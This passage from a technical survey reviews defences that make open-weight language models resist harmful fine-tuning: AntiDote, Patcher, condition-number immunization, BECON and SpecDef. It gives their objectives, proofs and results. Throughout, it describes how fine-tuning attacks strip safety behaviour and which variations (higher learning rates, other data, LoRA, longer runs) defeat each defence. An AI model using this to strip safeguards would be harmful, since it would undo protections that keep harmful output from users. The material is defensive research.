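*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, as the attacker. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which a provider applies after fine-tuning.

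When the defended model processes a harmful request, the hypernetwork takes the activations of a chosen layer and outputs a LoRA patch for that layer. Producing a patch takes one pass through the hypernetwork instead of a full fine-tuning run. Because the input is the model's activations, the patches can change as the defence improves.

Training is a game with two alternating phases. Let $x$ be a harmful request with a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, and let $\theta'$ be the weights with the patch added. Both players care about the margin

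$$m = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_h\mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_s\mid x),$$

which is positive when the patched model finds the harmful answer more likely than the safe one.

1. In the attacker's phase, the defended model stays fixed and the hypernetwork learns to raise $\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
2. In the defender's phase, the hypernetwork stays fixed and the model learns to lower $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The defender trains only a set of LoRA weights on top of the frozen original model.

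The logistic function gives the larger gradient to whichever player is losing. If the patch barely moves the model, the hypernetwork's gradient is large and the defender's is small.

To keep the model useful, the defender removes the patch before measuring performance on harmless tasks. The full objective for the defender is

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta') + 0.8\,L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + 0.3\,L_{\text{KL}}(\theta),$$

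where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss from the second phase and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-word loss. $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the model's predictions relative to the original model. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this separation lets the model learn safety and usefulness as two skills that do not interfere. That goes too far, because both gradients still update the same LoRA weights and can pull them in opposite directions. TAR also measures its retain loss on the unattacked model, and it still lost more than ten points on MMLU.

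A more distinctive advantage is that the hypernetwork is differentiable. The defender can in principle compute exactly how a change in the defended model's weights alters the next patch, whereas TAR's straight-through estimator leaves out how the attack changes in response. But the exact gradient describes how the hypernetwork's patches change, and nothing in the objective makes those patches resemble the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. The hypernetwork tailors a patch to each request, while a real attacker needs one set of weights for all of them. The objective also fully rewards a patch for making the harmful answer more likely than the safe one, even if the patch ruins the model's general ability.

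### What AntiDote achieved

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on data that was 20% harmful and measured its harmful score afterwards. Averaged over the ten models, the scores were:

- 38.6% with ordinary alignment;
- 32.2% with Vaccine;
- 29.0% with TAR;
- 9.6% with Booster;
- 7.4% with AntiDote.

AntiDote's scores ranged from 5.1% to 9.8%, and it was more accurate than ordinary alignment on harmless tasks in nine of the ten models. Booster achieved most of the same improvement and did slightly better than AntiDote on one model, Aya Expanse 8B (9.6% compared with 9.8%). The conference paper does not give the length or learning rate of the attack, so readers can infer little about AntiDote's attack horizon from the results.

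A second experiment fine-tuned defended models on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. AntiDote had the lowest average harmful score, 6.3%, compared with 7.3% for Booster and 15.2% for ordinary alignment. On school mathematics problems, however, Booster had a lower harmful score (6.5%) than AntiDote (8.8%). The paper describes the training data for this experiment as harmless in one place and as one-fifth harmful in another.

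Sanyal and colleagues also ran 52 attacks that included jailbreak prompts, manipulation of internal states and direct changes to the weights. AntiDote kept harmful scores low against most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better against requests framed as hypothetical and requests buried among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to such requests making the activations look normal and so fooling the hypernetwork. But this does not fit the method, because the hypernetwork only generates patches during training and is not used when the finished model answers.

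AntiDote needs fairly modest computing resources for training. For a model with 12 billion parameters, it used 73.6 GB of memory, compared with 82.5 GB for Booster, and took only slightly longer.

### Patcher: storing an attack and reusing it

Patcher, from June 2026, generates its perturbation by actually fine-tuning the model on harmful data. It alternates between attack and defence:

1. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, the simulated attacker takes 300 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning on harmful answers and reaches $\theta_{\text{att}}$.
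2. The defender stores the total change in the weights, $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$, which is the attack vector.
3. For the next 1,000 updates, the defender adds this same $\delta$ to the weights and trains the model to give safe answers both with and without it.
4. The attacker starts again from the improved weights and produces a new vector. The whole cycle runs 15 times.

During the defence stage, the loss is

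$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{CE}}(\theta+\delta;\,D_{\text{safe}}) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $D_{\text{safe}}$ is a set of safe answers. The first term makes the attacked model safe, and the second keeps the unattacked model safe and coherent. Patcher's developers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A higher $\alpha$ gave more resistance, but at $\alpha = 1$, with the second term gone, training became unstable and the model could produce incoherent text.

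Reuse saves a great deal of computation. Patcher takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence updates, or 0.3 per update, compared with 64 per update for TAR.

Patcher protects against a large shift in one direction at a time, whereas sharpness-aware methods protect against a small shift in any direction. By the estimate used earlier for Zephyr, the first Adam step at Patcher's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ moves a model with 1.5 billion parameters by about 0.39, which is 39 times the radius that Fan and colleagues used in sharpness-aware unlearning. The simulated attack then continues for another 299 steps. Patcher therefore trains against shifts as large as those in a real attack, but without the min-max guarantee. Its success depends on whether resistance to one attack vector carries over to the next.

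Some evidence suggests that it does. The loss on safe answers rose more slowly in later simulated attacks, even though each attack used new random samples of harmful data. The loss on harmful answers also stayed higher along the attack path than it did after ordinary alignment, although the defence stage never trains on harmful answers.

### How much error the shortcuts add

Patcher makes two approximations, each with a proven bound on its error. It simulates a shorter attack than the real one, and it keeps using an attack vector after the weights have changed.

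Let $z_T(\theta)$ be the weights after $T$ attack steps with learning rate $\eta$, and let $L_+$ be the loss on safe answers. The defender wants the gradient of $L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))$ with respect to $\theta$, where $T_{\text{test}}$ is the number of steps in the real attack. The relative error $\sigma$ is the distance between the defender's estimate and this true gradient, divided by the length of the true gradient.

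The first proposition concerns an estimate from a fresh attack of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps:

$$\sigma \le \eta\big[M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The second term grows with the gap between the two attack lengths. The first term remains even without a gap because it comes from the straight-through shortcut, which Patcher shares with TAR.

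For the second proposition, both attacks have the same length $T$, but the defender has made $k$ updates since computing the attack vector:

$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_-M_+Tk + O(\eta^3), \qquad B_\eta \approx \eta M_-T$$

Reuse adds only the term with $\eta^2$. After $k$ updates, the starting point has moved by an amount proportional to $\eta k$. A fresh attack from there would follow slightly different slopes, so its vector would differ from the old one by only a fraction of that movement, about $\eta M_-T$. The error is the product of the movement and this fraction, both of which are small and proportional to $\eta$.

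If $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+$ are both 0.0001, $T = 300$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the straight-through shortcut contributes 0.03 to the bound and reuse adds 0.003. If the surface is ten times as curved, each contributes about 0.3, so the reuse term isn't always negligible, even though it is second-order.

Both propositions assume smooth losses and plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, but Patcher trains with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on random batches. The first also assumes that the real attack follows the same path as the simulated one but continues further. The second assumes that the defender trains only on the attacked weights, which corresponds to the unstable setting $\alpha = 1$. A bound on the gradient's error also doesn't measure how often an attack will succeed.

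Experiments match the direction of both results but not always their size. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved the defence. But if the real attack runs for 2,000 steps, this change only reduces the difference in length between the two attacks from 1,950 steps to 1,700, which lowers the first bound by at most 13% if the other constants stay fixed. Most of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps that longer simulated attacks find more damaging directions.

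Reusing each vector for more updates also weakened the defense. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% when the defender kept each vector for 200 updates, 11.0% for 500, and 18.2% for 1,000, the number used in the main experiments.

### Results against full-parameter attacks

The Patcher experiments applied each defence to models that could follow basic instructions but had no safety training. The test attack then fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful BeaverTails examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, averaged over five random seeds.

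| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 56.0% | 56.2% | 90.7% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 70.9% | 92.8% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 52.0% | 88.4% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.4% | 80.8% |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 33.1% | 56.4% |

Patcher did best on every model, but it was much less effective on the larger ones. Even with Patcher, Llama-3-8B complied with more than half of the requests after the attack.

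Patcher probably helps, but how much is uncertain because the measured advantage depends on who grades the answers. For the main results, the language model Qwen3-Max graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 51.1% with ordinary alignment and 20.9% with Patcher, a reduction of 59%. When four other language models did the grading, Patcher still had the lowest average, but the reduction was only 22% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, the rates were 21.6% and 16.9%. A student also labelled 650 answers by hand, and agreed with between 74% and 81% of Qwen3-Max's harmful ratings.

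The comparison with the earlier defences is weaker still, because Patcher's developers ran those defences themselves. They searched for good settings for Vaccine and Booster, but when they replaced the mathematics problems with general instructions, the Booster model scored 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something had gone wrong with it. TAR received 250 outer updates, while the other methods received 15,000. It is also meant to protect an existing safeguard, which these models lacked. On Llama-3-8B, Patcher's developers ran out of memory, so they tested the model that TAR's own researchers had released. This was the only model on which TAR beat ordinary alignment on AdvBench.

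Booster performed very differently in the AntiDote experiments, where it cut the average harmful score by three quarters. In both sets of tests, a fifth of the attack data was harmful. Neither team compared AntiDote with Patcher, and Zloczower and colleagues tested neither method, so there is no independent evidence on which is better.

Patcher's training took 2.25 hours and 44 GB of memory, compared with 1 hour and 35 GB for ordinary alignment. Booster took 3.32 hours, and TAR took 2.5 hours and 71 GB for its 250 updates. A parallel version of Patcher, which runs the attack on separate GPUs while the defence continues with an older vector, took 1.55 hours but used 91 GB in total. Its AdvBench result was almost the same, at 19.0%, but attack success on BeaverTails requests rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

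### Attacks that differ from the rehearsal

Patcher simulates attacks with BeaverTails data, one optimiser and one learning rate, and the defence weakens when the real attack differs from these. After fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, a different collection of unsafe answers, the attack success rate was 71.4% on AdvBench but only 15.7% on BeaverTails requests. A developer who tested only on BeaverTails requests would have missed the failure.

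Raising the learning rate fivefold increased the attack's average success rate against Patcher over the three sets of requests from 20.9% to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% against ordinary alignment. Patcher had no clear advantage when the attack used the DPO loss in its first half. In two settings, the attack's success rates were 44.6% and 42.1% against Patcher, and 46.8% and 40.7% against ordinary alignment.

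LoRA attacks also removed most of Patcher's benefit. At the higher learning rate, they succeeded 61% to 63% of the time against Patcher and 68% to 74% of the time against ordinary alignment. At the original learning rate, the smaller LoRA attack did almost nothing to either model. The Patcher model also learned less mathematics from LoRA at that rate, solving 17% to 20% of the problems, compared with 29.6% after full-parameter fine-tuning. Patcher's developers suggest that a model trained to ignore large weight changes may respond too little to LoRA's restricted updates. But the model with ordinary alignment solved only 16% after the same LoRA runs, so these results do not show that Patcher makes a model harder to train.

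Patcher still resisted attacks better than ordinary alignment when the attacker trained for more steps on the same 1,000 examples, but larger datasets weakened the defence. Fresh examples also did more damage than repeated ones to sharpness-aware unlearning. Patcher's developers suggest that attacks using small datasets follow similar paths, which a few stored vectors can represent, while larger datasets produce more varied paths.

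## Condition numbers and BECON: making the harmful task slow to learn

Patcher lost much of its effect when attackers changed the data, the learning rate or the kind of fine-tuning. These attacks all use gradient descent to reduce the harmful loss, so curvature methods try to shape that loss in a way that makes gradient descent slow.

### Why curvature governs speed

Take a model with two parameters and the loss

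$$L(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2\big).$$

The surface is a long, narrow valley with curvature 100 across it (along $\theta_1$) and 1 along its length (along $\theta_2$). A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta_1$ by $1-100\eta$ and $\theta_2$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $\theta_1$ overshoots zero by more at each step. At $\eta = 0.01$, $\theta_1$ reaches zero in one step, but $\theta_2$ shrinks by only 1% a step and takes about 458 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. If the two curvatures were equal, a single step could bring both parameters to zero, using a learning rate of 0.01 if both were 100 or 1 if both were 1.

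What slows descent is therefore the ratio of the curvatures, the condition number $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. With $\eta = 1/\sigma_{\max}$, the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\kappa$ per step, so reaching 1% takes about $4.6\kappa$ steps when $\kappa$ is large. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves a more general bound,

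$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum. It holds for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

An attacker can cut the 458 steps to about 230 by raising the learning rate to 0.0198. Accelerated methods, which reuse information from earlier steps, can take even fewer. According to *Acceleration Methods* (2021), the worst-case limit for methods that use only gradients depends on the square root of $\kappa$, and for $\kappa = 100$ it corresponds to about 23 steps. Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, would remove most of the slowdown in this example because the steep and flat directions line up with the two parameters. In a real network, these directions usually don't line up with individual parameters.

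### From IMMA to a definition

This line of work took the idea of immunizing a model against one task but not others from image generation. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) protected Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, with two loops much like MLAC's. Each inner loop takes only one step towards a forbidden concept, but it starts from the parameters the simulated attacker reached in the previous loop, so the attacker gets stronger as training goes on.

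One test of IMMA started with models from which another method had erased a type of object, such as parachutes. Without IMMA, three epochs of LoRA raised the share of recognisable pictures of the erased object from 1.3% to 45.5%, averaged over ten objects. With IMMA, the share reached only 2.2%. But IMMA also reduced accuracy on the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%. Its protection was short-lived for artistic styles. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) brought back an erased Van Gogh style within ten epochs of LoRA.

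IMMA came without an account of when immunization is possible. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, by Zheng, Bai, Bullins and Yeh, supplies one for a much simpler model. Each input is a list of numbers, and the released model multiplies it by a square matrix $\theta$ to produce features. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and trains a linear predictor $w$ on the features to minimise a squared error. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is

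$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H,$$

where the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful task's inputs, so $K_H$ records how much those inputs vary in each direction. The harmless task has its own matrices $K_P$ and $H_P$. The model counts as immunized if:

- the condition number of $H_H$ is much higher than it would be if the attacker trained on the raw inputs;
- the condition number of $H_P$ is no higher than on the raw inputs;
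- the model still performs well on the harmless task.

For an invertible $\theta$, the last condition holds automatically, because a suitable predictor can undo $\theta$'s effect on the inputs. A predictor can do the same for the harmful task, so an immunized linear model loses no information. Immunization only slows gradient descent on the harmful task, and an attacker who used Newton's method would finish in one step.

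### When one task can be slow and the other fast

Suppose the inputs have two features. The harmless data vary 100 times as much in the first feature as in the second, and the harmful data do the reverse:

$$K_P = \begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both condition numbers are 100. If $\theta$ multiplies the first feature by 0.1, the harmless Hessian becomes the identity, with a condition number of 1, while the harmful Hessian has entries 0.01 and 100 and a condition number of 10,000. Plain gradient descent then takes one step to learn the harmless task and about 46,000 to learn the harmful one.

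If the two datasets had the same matrix $K$, every choice of $\theta$ would affect both tasks equally, so immunization would be impossible. Zheng, Bai and colleagues express this through the angles between the datasets' main directions of variation, and say that immunization fails when these directions line up in the same order. This condition is a little too strict, because if $K_H$ had entries 2 and 1 instead, its directions would line up with those of $K_P$, yet the same $\theta$ would raise the harmful condition number from 2 to 50.

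A more exact limit comes from the ratio of the harmful data's variation to the harmless data's in each direction. If $r$ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest, the harmful condition number is at most $r$ times the harmless one. Harmful and harmless text share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a language model's defender may have less room to raise the harmful condition number above the harmless one than this example suggests.

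To find $\theta$, Zheng, Bai and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary training loss. For a matrix $S$ with $k$ non-zero singular values, the penalty that raises the condition number is

$$R_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}.$$

The denominator is half the difference between the average squared singular value and the smallest squared singular value. If all the singular values are equal, the denominator is zero and the penalty is infinite. A small enough gradient step on this penalty shrinks the smallest singular value relative to all the others, so the condition number is guaranteed to rise. A companion penalty, half the difference between the largest squared singular value and the average, lowers the condition number of the harmless task. Each guarantee applies to its penalty alone. Training adds both penalties to the task loss,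 and according to the paper, the guarantees may not hold for the combined loss.

### Results on linear models and vision networks

On a dataset of house sales, the harmful task was to predict the price and the harmless one was to predict the size of the plot. The method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and cut the harmless task's to about a twentieth. IMMA raised both, the harmful task's by a factor of 7 and the harmless task's by 3.5. With handwritten digits, where recognising one digit was harmful and recognising another was harmless, the method worked for all 90 pairs, while IMMA worked for one.

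Zheng, Bai and colleagues then tested two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The harmful task was either recognising car models or telling which country a photo came from.

| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number, after ÷ before | Harmless condition number, after ÷ before | ImageNet accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
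| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The immunized networks learned to recognise cars more slowly than any of the alternatives tested, but the simulated attacker trained only a new final layer. Someone who downloads the network can also train the earlier layers, changing the features that make the task slow to learn. The condition numbers in the table don't apply to that attack.

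### Why a high condition number is not enough

BECON, published in November 2026, starts from a flaw in the argument for condition numbers. The convergence bound is an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the minimum, so the attacker can reach the minimum quickly even if the bound falls slowly.

The two-parameter valley shows how much this matters. At $(1, 0)$ the loss is 50, and one step at $\eta = 0.01$ brings it to zero. At $(0, 10)$ the loss is also 50, but the same step removes only 2% of it. The condition number is 100 in both cases, but the gradient's length is 100 at the first point and 10 at the second. Even from $(1, 1)$, where both parameters need to move, one step removes 99% of the loss. The remaining 458 steps along the valley floor would hardly matter to an attacker.

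*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* therefore proves a lower limit on the loss that remains, which takes account of both quantities. Let $\Delta_t = L(\theta_t) - L^*$ be the gap between the harmful loss after $t$ steps and its minimum. If $\kappa > 2$ and the learning rate lies between $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ and $2/\sigma_{\max}$, then

$$\Delta_t \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3t}\Delta_0 \;-\; c\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t-1-i)}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2,$$

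where $c = \big(\eta - \tfrac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\big)\big(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\big)$. (The paper's statement of the theorem omits the gradient at the released weights, $i=0$, but the argument in its proof requires it.) A high $\kappa$ keeps the first term large and small gradients keep the second one small, so BECON's developers conclude that a defence needs both.

The theorem supports the part about gradients better than the part about $\kappa$. Its proof passes through a simpler inequality,

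$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \ge L(\theta_t) - \eta\big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}\eta\big)\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2,$$

which is tighter than the final result and doesn't contain the condition number. $\kappa$ appears only when the proof replaces part of the gradient term with a looser limit. So small gradients along the whole path are enough to keep training slow, and the theorem does not establish that raising $\kappa$ slows it further.

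Curvature still matters in two other ways. For a strongly convex loss, $\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge 2\sigma_{\min}\Delta$, so the gradient can be small while the loss is far above its minimum only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny. For example, with a gap of $\Delta = 3$ and a gradient of length 0.01, $\sigma_{\min}$ can be at most 0.000017. A high $\sigma_{\max}$ helps by forcing the attacker to use a low learning rate. Rosati and colleagues object to defences that only flatten the loss surface because a flatter surface lets the attacker take larger steps.

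### Strong convexity and real language models

Strong convexity is an awkward assumption for a method that aims to create a plateau. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a strongly convex function can't have a very small gradient while its value is far above the minimum. BECON's developers reply that their method deliberately lowers $\sigma_{\min}$, which weakens this restriction. This is consistent, but the theory then allows a plateau only where strong convexity almost fails. The weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses to prove fast convergence, would not help. It requires the squared gradient norm to grow with the gap between the function's value and its minimum, so it rules out high plateaus in the same way.

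LoRA fine-tuning violates the assumption of strong convexity. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, but multiplying LoRA's matrix $B$ by any nonzero number and dividing $A$ by the same number leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged. Every minimum therefore belongs to a continuous set of equally good ones, along which the curvature is zero. If the condition number includes these directions, it is infinite at the minimum even without a defence, yet attackers still reach the minimum easily.

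Assuming convexity also rules out the problem that limits Booster. On a convex surface, gradient descent at the learning rates in the theorem never makes the gradient larger, so a small gradient at release would stay small throughout the attack. A language model's loss doesn't guarantee this, and BECON's training can shrink gradients only at and near the released weights. The analysis also assumes full-batch gradient descent, whereas the attacks in the experiments use AdamW on small batches.

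### What BECON trains

BECON adds three terms to the ordinary loss on safe answers:

$$L_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k\|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2.$$

The plateau loss is Booster's penalty with weights on the individual examples:

$$L_{\text{plateau}} = \sum_i w_i\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta')\big].$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on harmful example $i$, and $\theta'$ denotes the weights after one short harmful step. Examples whose loss changes most in that step get a larger weight $w_i$. The step length of 0.1 and the $\lambda_1$ of 5 match Booster's defaults. The weighting makes little difference by itself. On Llama-2-7B, the plateau term alone gave harmful scores within about a point of Booster's on all three tasks tested.

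The other two terms are proxies for the condition number, which takes far too much computation to calculate for a language model. They use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which estimates the Hessian from gradients. The defender splits a batch of harmful examples into $K$ small groups and computes the average gradient $g_k$ of each. If $G$ is the matrix with these gradients as its columns, the estimate is proportional to $GG^\top$. Up to the constant of proportionality, its largest singular value is at least the largest $\|g_k\|^2$, and its smallest non-zero singular value is at most the smallest $\|g_k\|^2$ when the gradients are linearly independent. Lengthening the longest group gradient and shortening the shortest should therefore move these two singular values further apart.

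To change $\|g\|^2$, the defender needs its gradient, which is $2Hg$. As in sharpness-aware unlearning, a second gradient at nearby weights avoids computing $H$:

$$2Hg \approx \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla L(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon g)\big].$$

The defender does this only for the groups with the longest and shortest gradients, which adds two backward passes per update. Training on Llama-2-7B took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR in the same comparison, but used 60 GB of memory to TAR's 78 GB.

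The approximation is crude. With the main settings, a batch of 16 makes four groups, so the estimate has at most four non-zero singular values, and the smallest of these is a poor measure of curvature in the flattest of millions of directions. The estimate is also valid only if the gradients use answers sampled from the model's own predictions. BECON uses the real harmful answers, so the size of its gradients depends on how wrong the model is as well as on curvature. Switching to sampled answers changed harmful scores by at most 1.7 points, so using the real answers makes little practical difference. BECON's developers also measured the true spectrum in one LoRA module of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the condition number rose as intended.

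### Do the terms work against each other?

The plateau term shrinks the harmful gradient, while the last term enlarges the harmful gradient of one group. Both are possible if the groups' gradients point in different directions. Two groups with gradients of 10 and −10 have an average of zero, so the surface is flat for the whole batch but steep for each group. An attacker whose data resembled only one group would then have a steep gradient to follow. The groups are random and change with every batch, which makes this weakness harder to exploit but doesn't rule it out.

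In practice the terms do not cancel out. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful.

| Defence | Film reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Condition-number terms only | 12.5% | 13.6% | 20.1% |
| Plateau term only | 13.1% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| BECON | 11.2% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

A separate ablation gives 10.4% for the plateau term alone on mathematics. For film reviews and news, the condition-number terms alone are almost as good as the full method. For mathematics, they do little alone but are useful when added to the plateau term. This pattern differs on Qwen3-4B, where the condition-number terms alone did better on mathematics than the full method (3.1% compared with 4.8%).

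These terms clearly help, but perhaps not by raising the condition number. Cross-entropy gradients grow as predictions get worse, so enlarging the gradients on harmful data could also raise the loss on that data and leave the attacker with more to learn. MLAC and TAR get some of their effect by raising this loss, which can be explained without a theory of conditioning.

### Fine-tuning services and relearning

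BECON's developers tested three models in the fine-tuning-service setting, again with 20% harmful data. The table averages their harmful scores over film reviews, news and mathematics.

| Model | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.6% | 47.2% | 23.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 26.5% | 25.5% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

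BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations, and its accuracy on the customers' tasks was close to Booster's. Its improvement over Booster was large on Gemma and negligible on Qwen2. The team also adapted the method of Zheng, Bai and colleagues to Llama-2-7B, where it gave slightly higher harmful scores than ordinary alignment on all three tasks. This is weak evidence against the method, because it was designed for linear models, but it shows that the original version doesn't transfer directly.

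BECON also protected against harmful data from another source, which few earlier defences had been tested on. When 10% of the examples came from a collection called PureBad instead of BeaverTails, BECON lowered the harmful score from 11–16% to below 3% on every task.

To test BECON on unlearning, its developers added its terms to NPO and removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, as Fan and colleagues had done with SAM. Before relearning, the model scored 26% on WMDP's biosecurity questions both with and without BECON. Three epochs of relearning raised the score to 51% with NPO alone but left it at 26% with BECON added. After relearning from 60 examples, the score was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. SAM had lowered the same 63% only to 55%, so BECON may well be the stronger of the two, although the set-ups differ in detail. These attacks are very short, however, because 60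 examples at four per update make only 15 updates per epoch.

### Open weights

For the open-weight setting, BECON's developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on harmful data alone and measured the harmful score after different numbers of epochs.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
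| Vaccine | 1.6% | 8.3% | 30.0% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON resists short attacks very well, but its protection is mostly gone by 50 epochs. Raising the learning rate also weakens it. Five epochs at $10^{-5}$ gave a harmful score of 1.0%, while five epochs at five times that rate gave 34.3%. This fits the theorem, which allows the remaining gap to shrink with every step and to shrink more at a higher learning rate. BECON's developers describe their method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

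The comparison with Booster is more damaging to the theory, because the two methods perform almost equally when the attacker trains only on harmful data, the case that the condition-number argument describes most directly. Booster did slightly better at most numbers of epochs, and BECON did slightly better at most learning rates. The extra terms therefore add little when the attacker controls the whole training run, whatever they contribute in a fine-tuning service.

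Small differences in the table mean little because each figure comes from a single run. RepNoise's harmful score after the 20-epoch attack was 15.7% in the first run, but 44.4% and 36.9% when the team repeated the attack with two other random seeds. BECON's score stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%, so its results are at least much more consistent.

The immunized model remained usable but lost some capability. Its MMLU score fell by only half a point, but its scores fell by 4.6 points on ARC-Easy, which tests science questions, and 3.7 points on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it solved 16.0% of them, compared with 18.2% for the original model. Full-parameter attacks with 100 harmful examples raised its harmful score to no more than 5.9%, but they ran for at most five epochs, and LoRA attacks had been just as ineffective in that time.

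## SpecDef: slowing all fine-tuning, and a proof of the limits

Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) raises a language model's curvature directly by rewriting a few weight matrices, which takes seconds. BECON needs harmful examples and hours of training to change curvature, which it can only estimate. SpecDef uses no harmful data and no simulated attacker, because it makes fine-tuning harder on any data, including harmless data.

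Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues introduced the idea as a "lock" on all further training in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, at a 2025 workshop on AI governance. Their early version was an iterative algorithm, which *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes as enlarging the weight matrices' leading singular values while optimising a retain loss. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues replaced the algorithm with a direct formula and proved limits on what such methods can achieve.

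### From singular values to curvature

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition splits this into three operations:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

$V^\top$ rotates the input, $\Sigma$ stretches each coordinate by its own factor, and $U$ rotates the result. (Either rotation may include a reflection.) The stretching factors are the singular values, and the largest, $\sigma_1$, is the maximum factor by which the matrix can scale the length of any input.

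Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow gradient descent: trapping it in a poor local minimum, starting it far from a good one, or raising the curvature. They reject the first because poor minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. The second is no more promising, since pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks.

That leaves curvature. As in the one-parameter bowl, gradient descent diverges at learning rates above $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the largest curvature. At a rate of $1/\beta$,

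$$k = \frac{2\beta\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps are enough to reach a point where the gradient is no longer than $\varepsilon$. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and its minimum. Raising $\beta$ by a factor of 10,000 raises this number by the same factor. With an accelerated method on a convex loss, the corresponding number grows only with $\sqrt{\beta}$, or a hundredfold. But like the convergence bound behind condition numbers, these formulas give only a sufficient number of steps, and an attacker may need far fewer. The limit on the learning rate is the firmer part of the theory.

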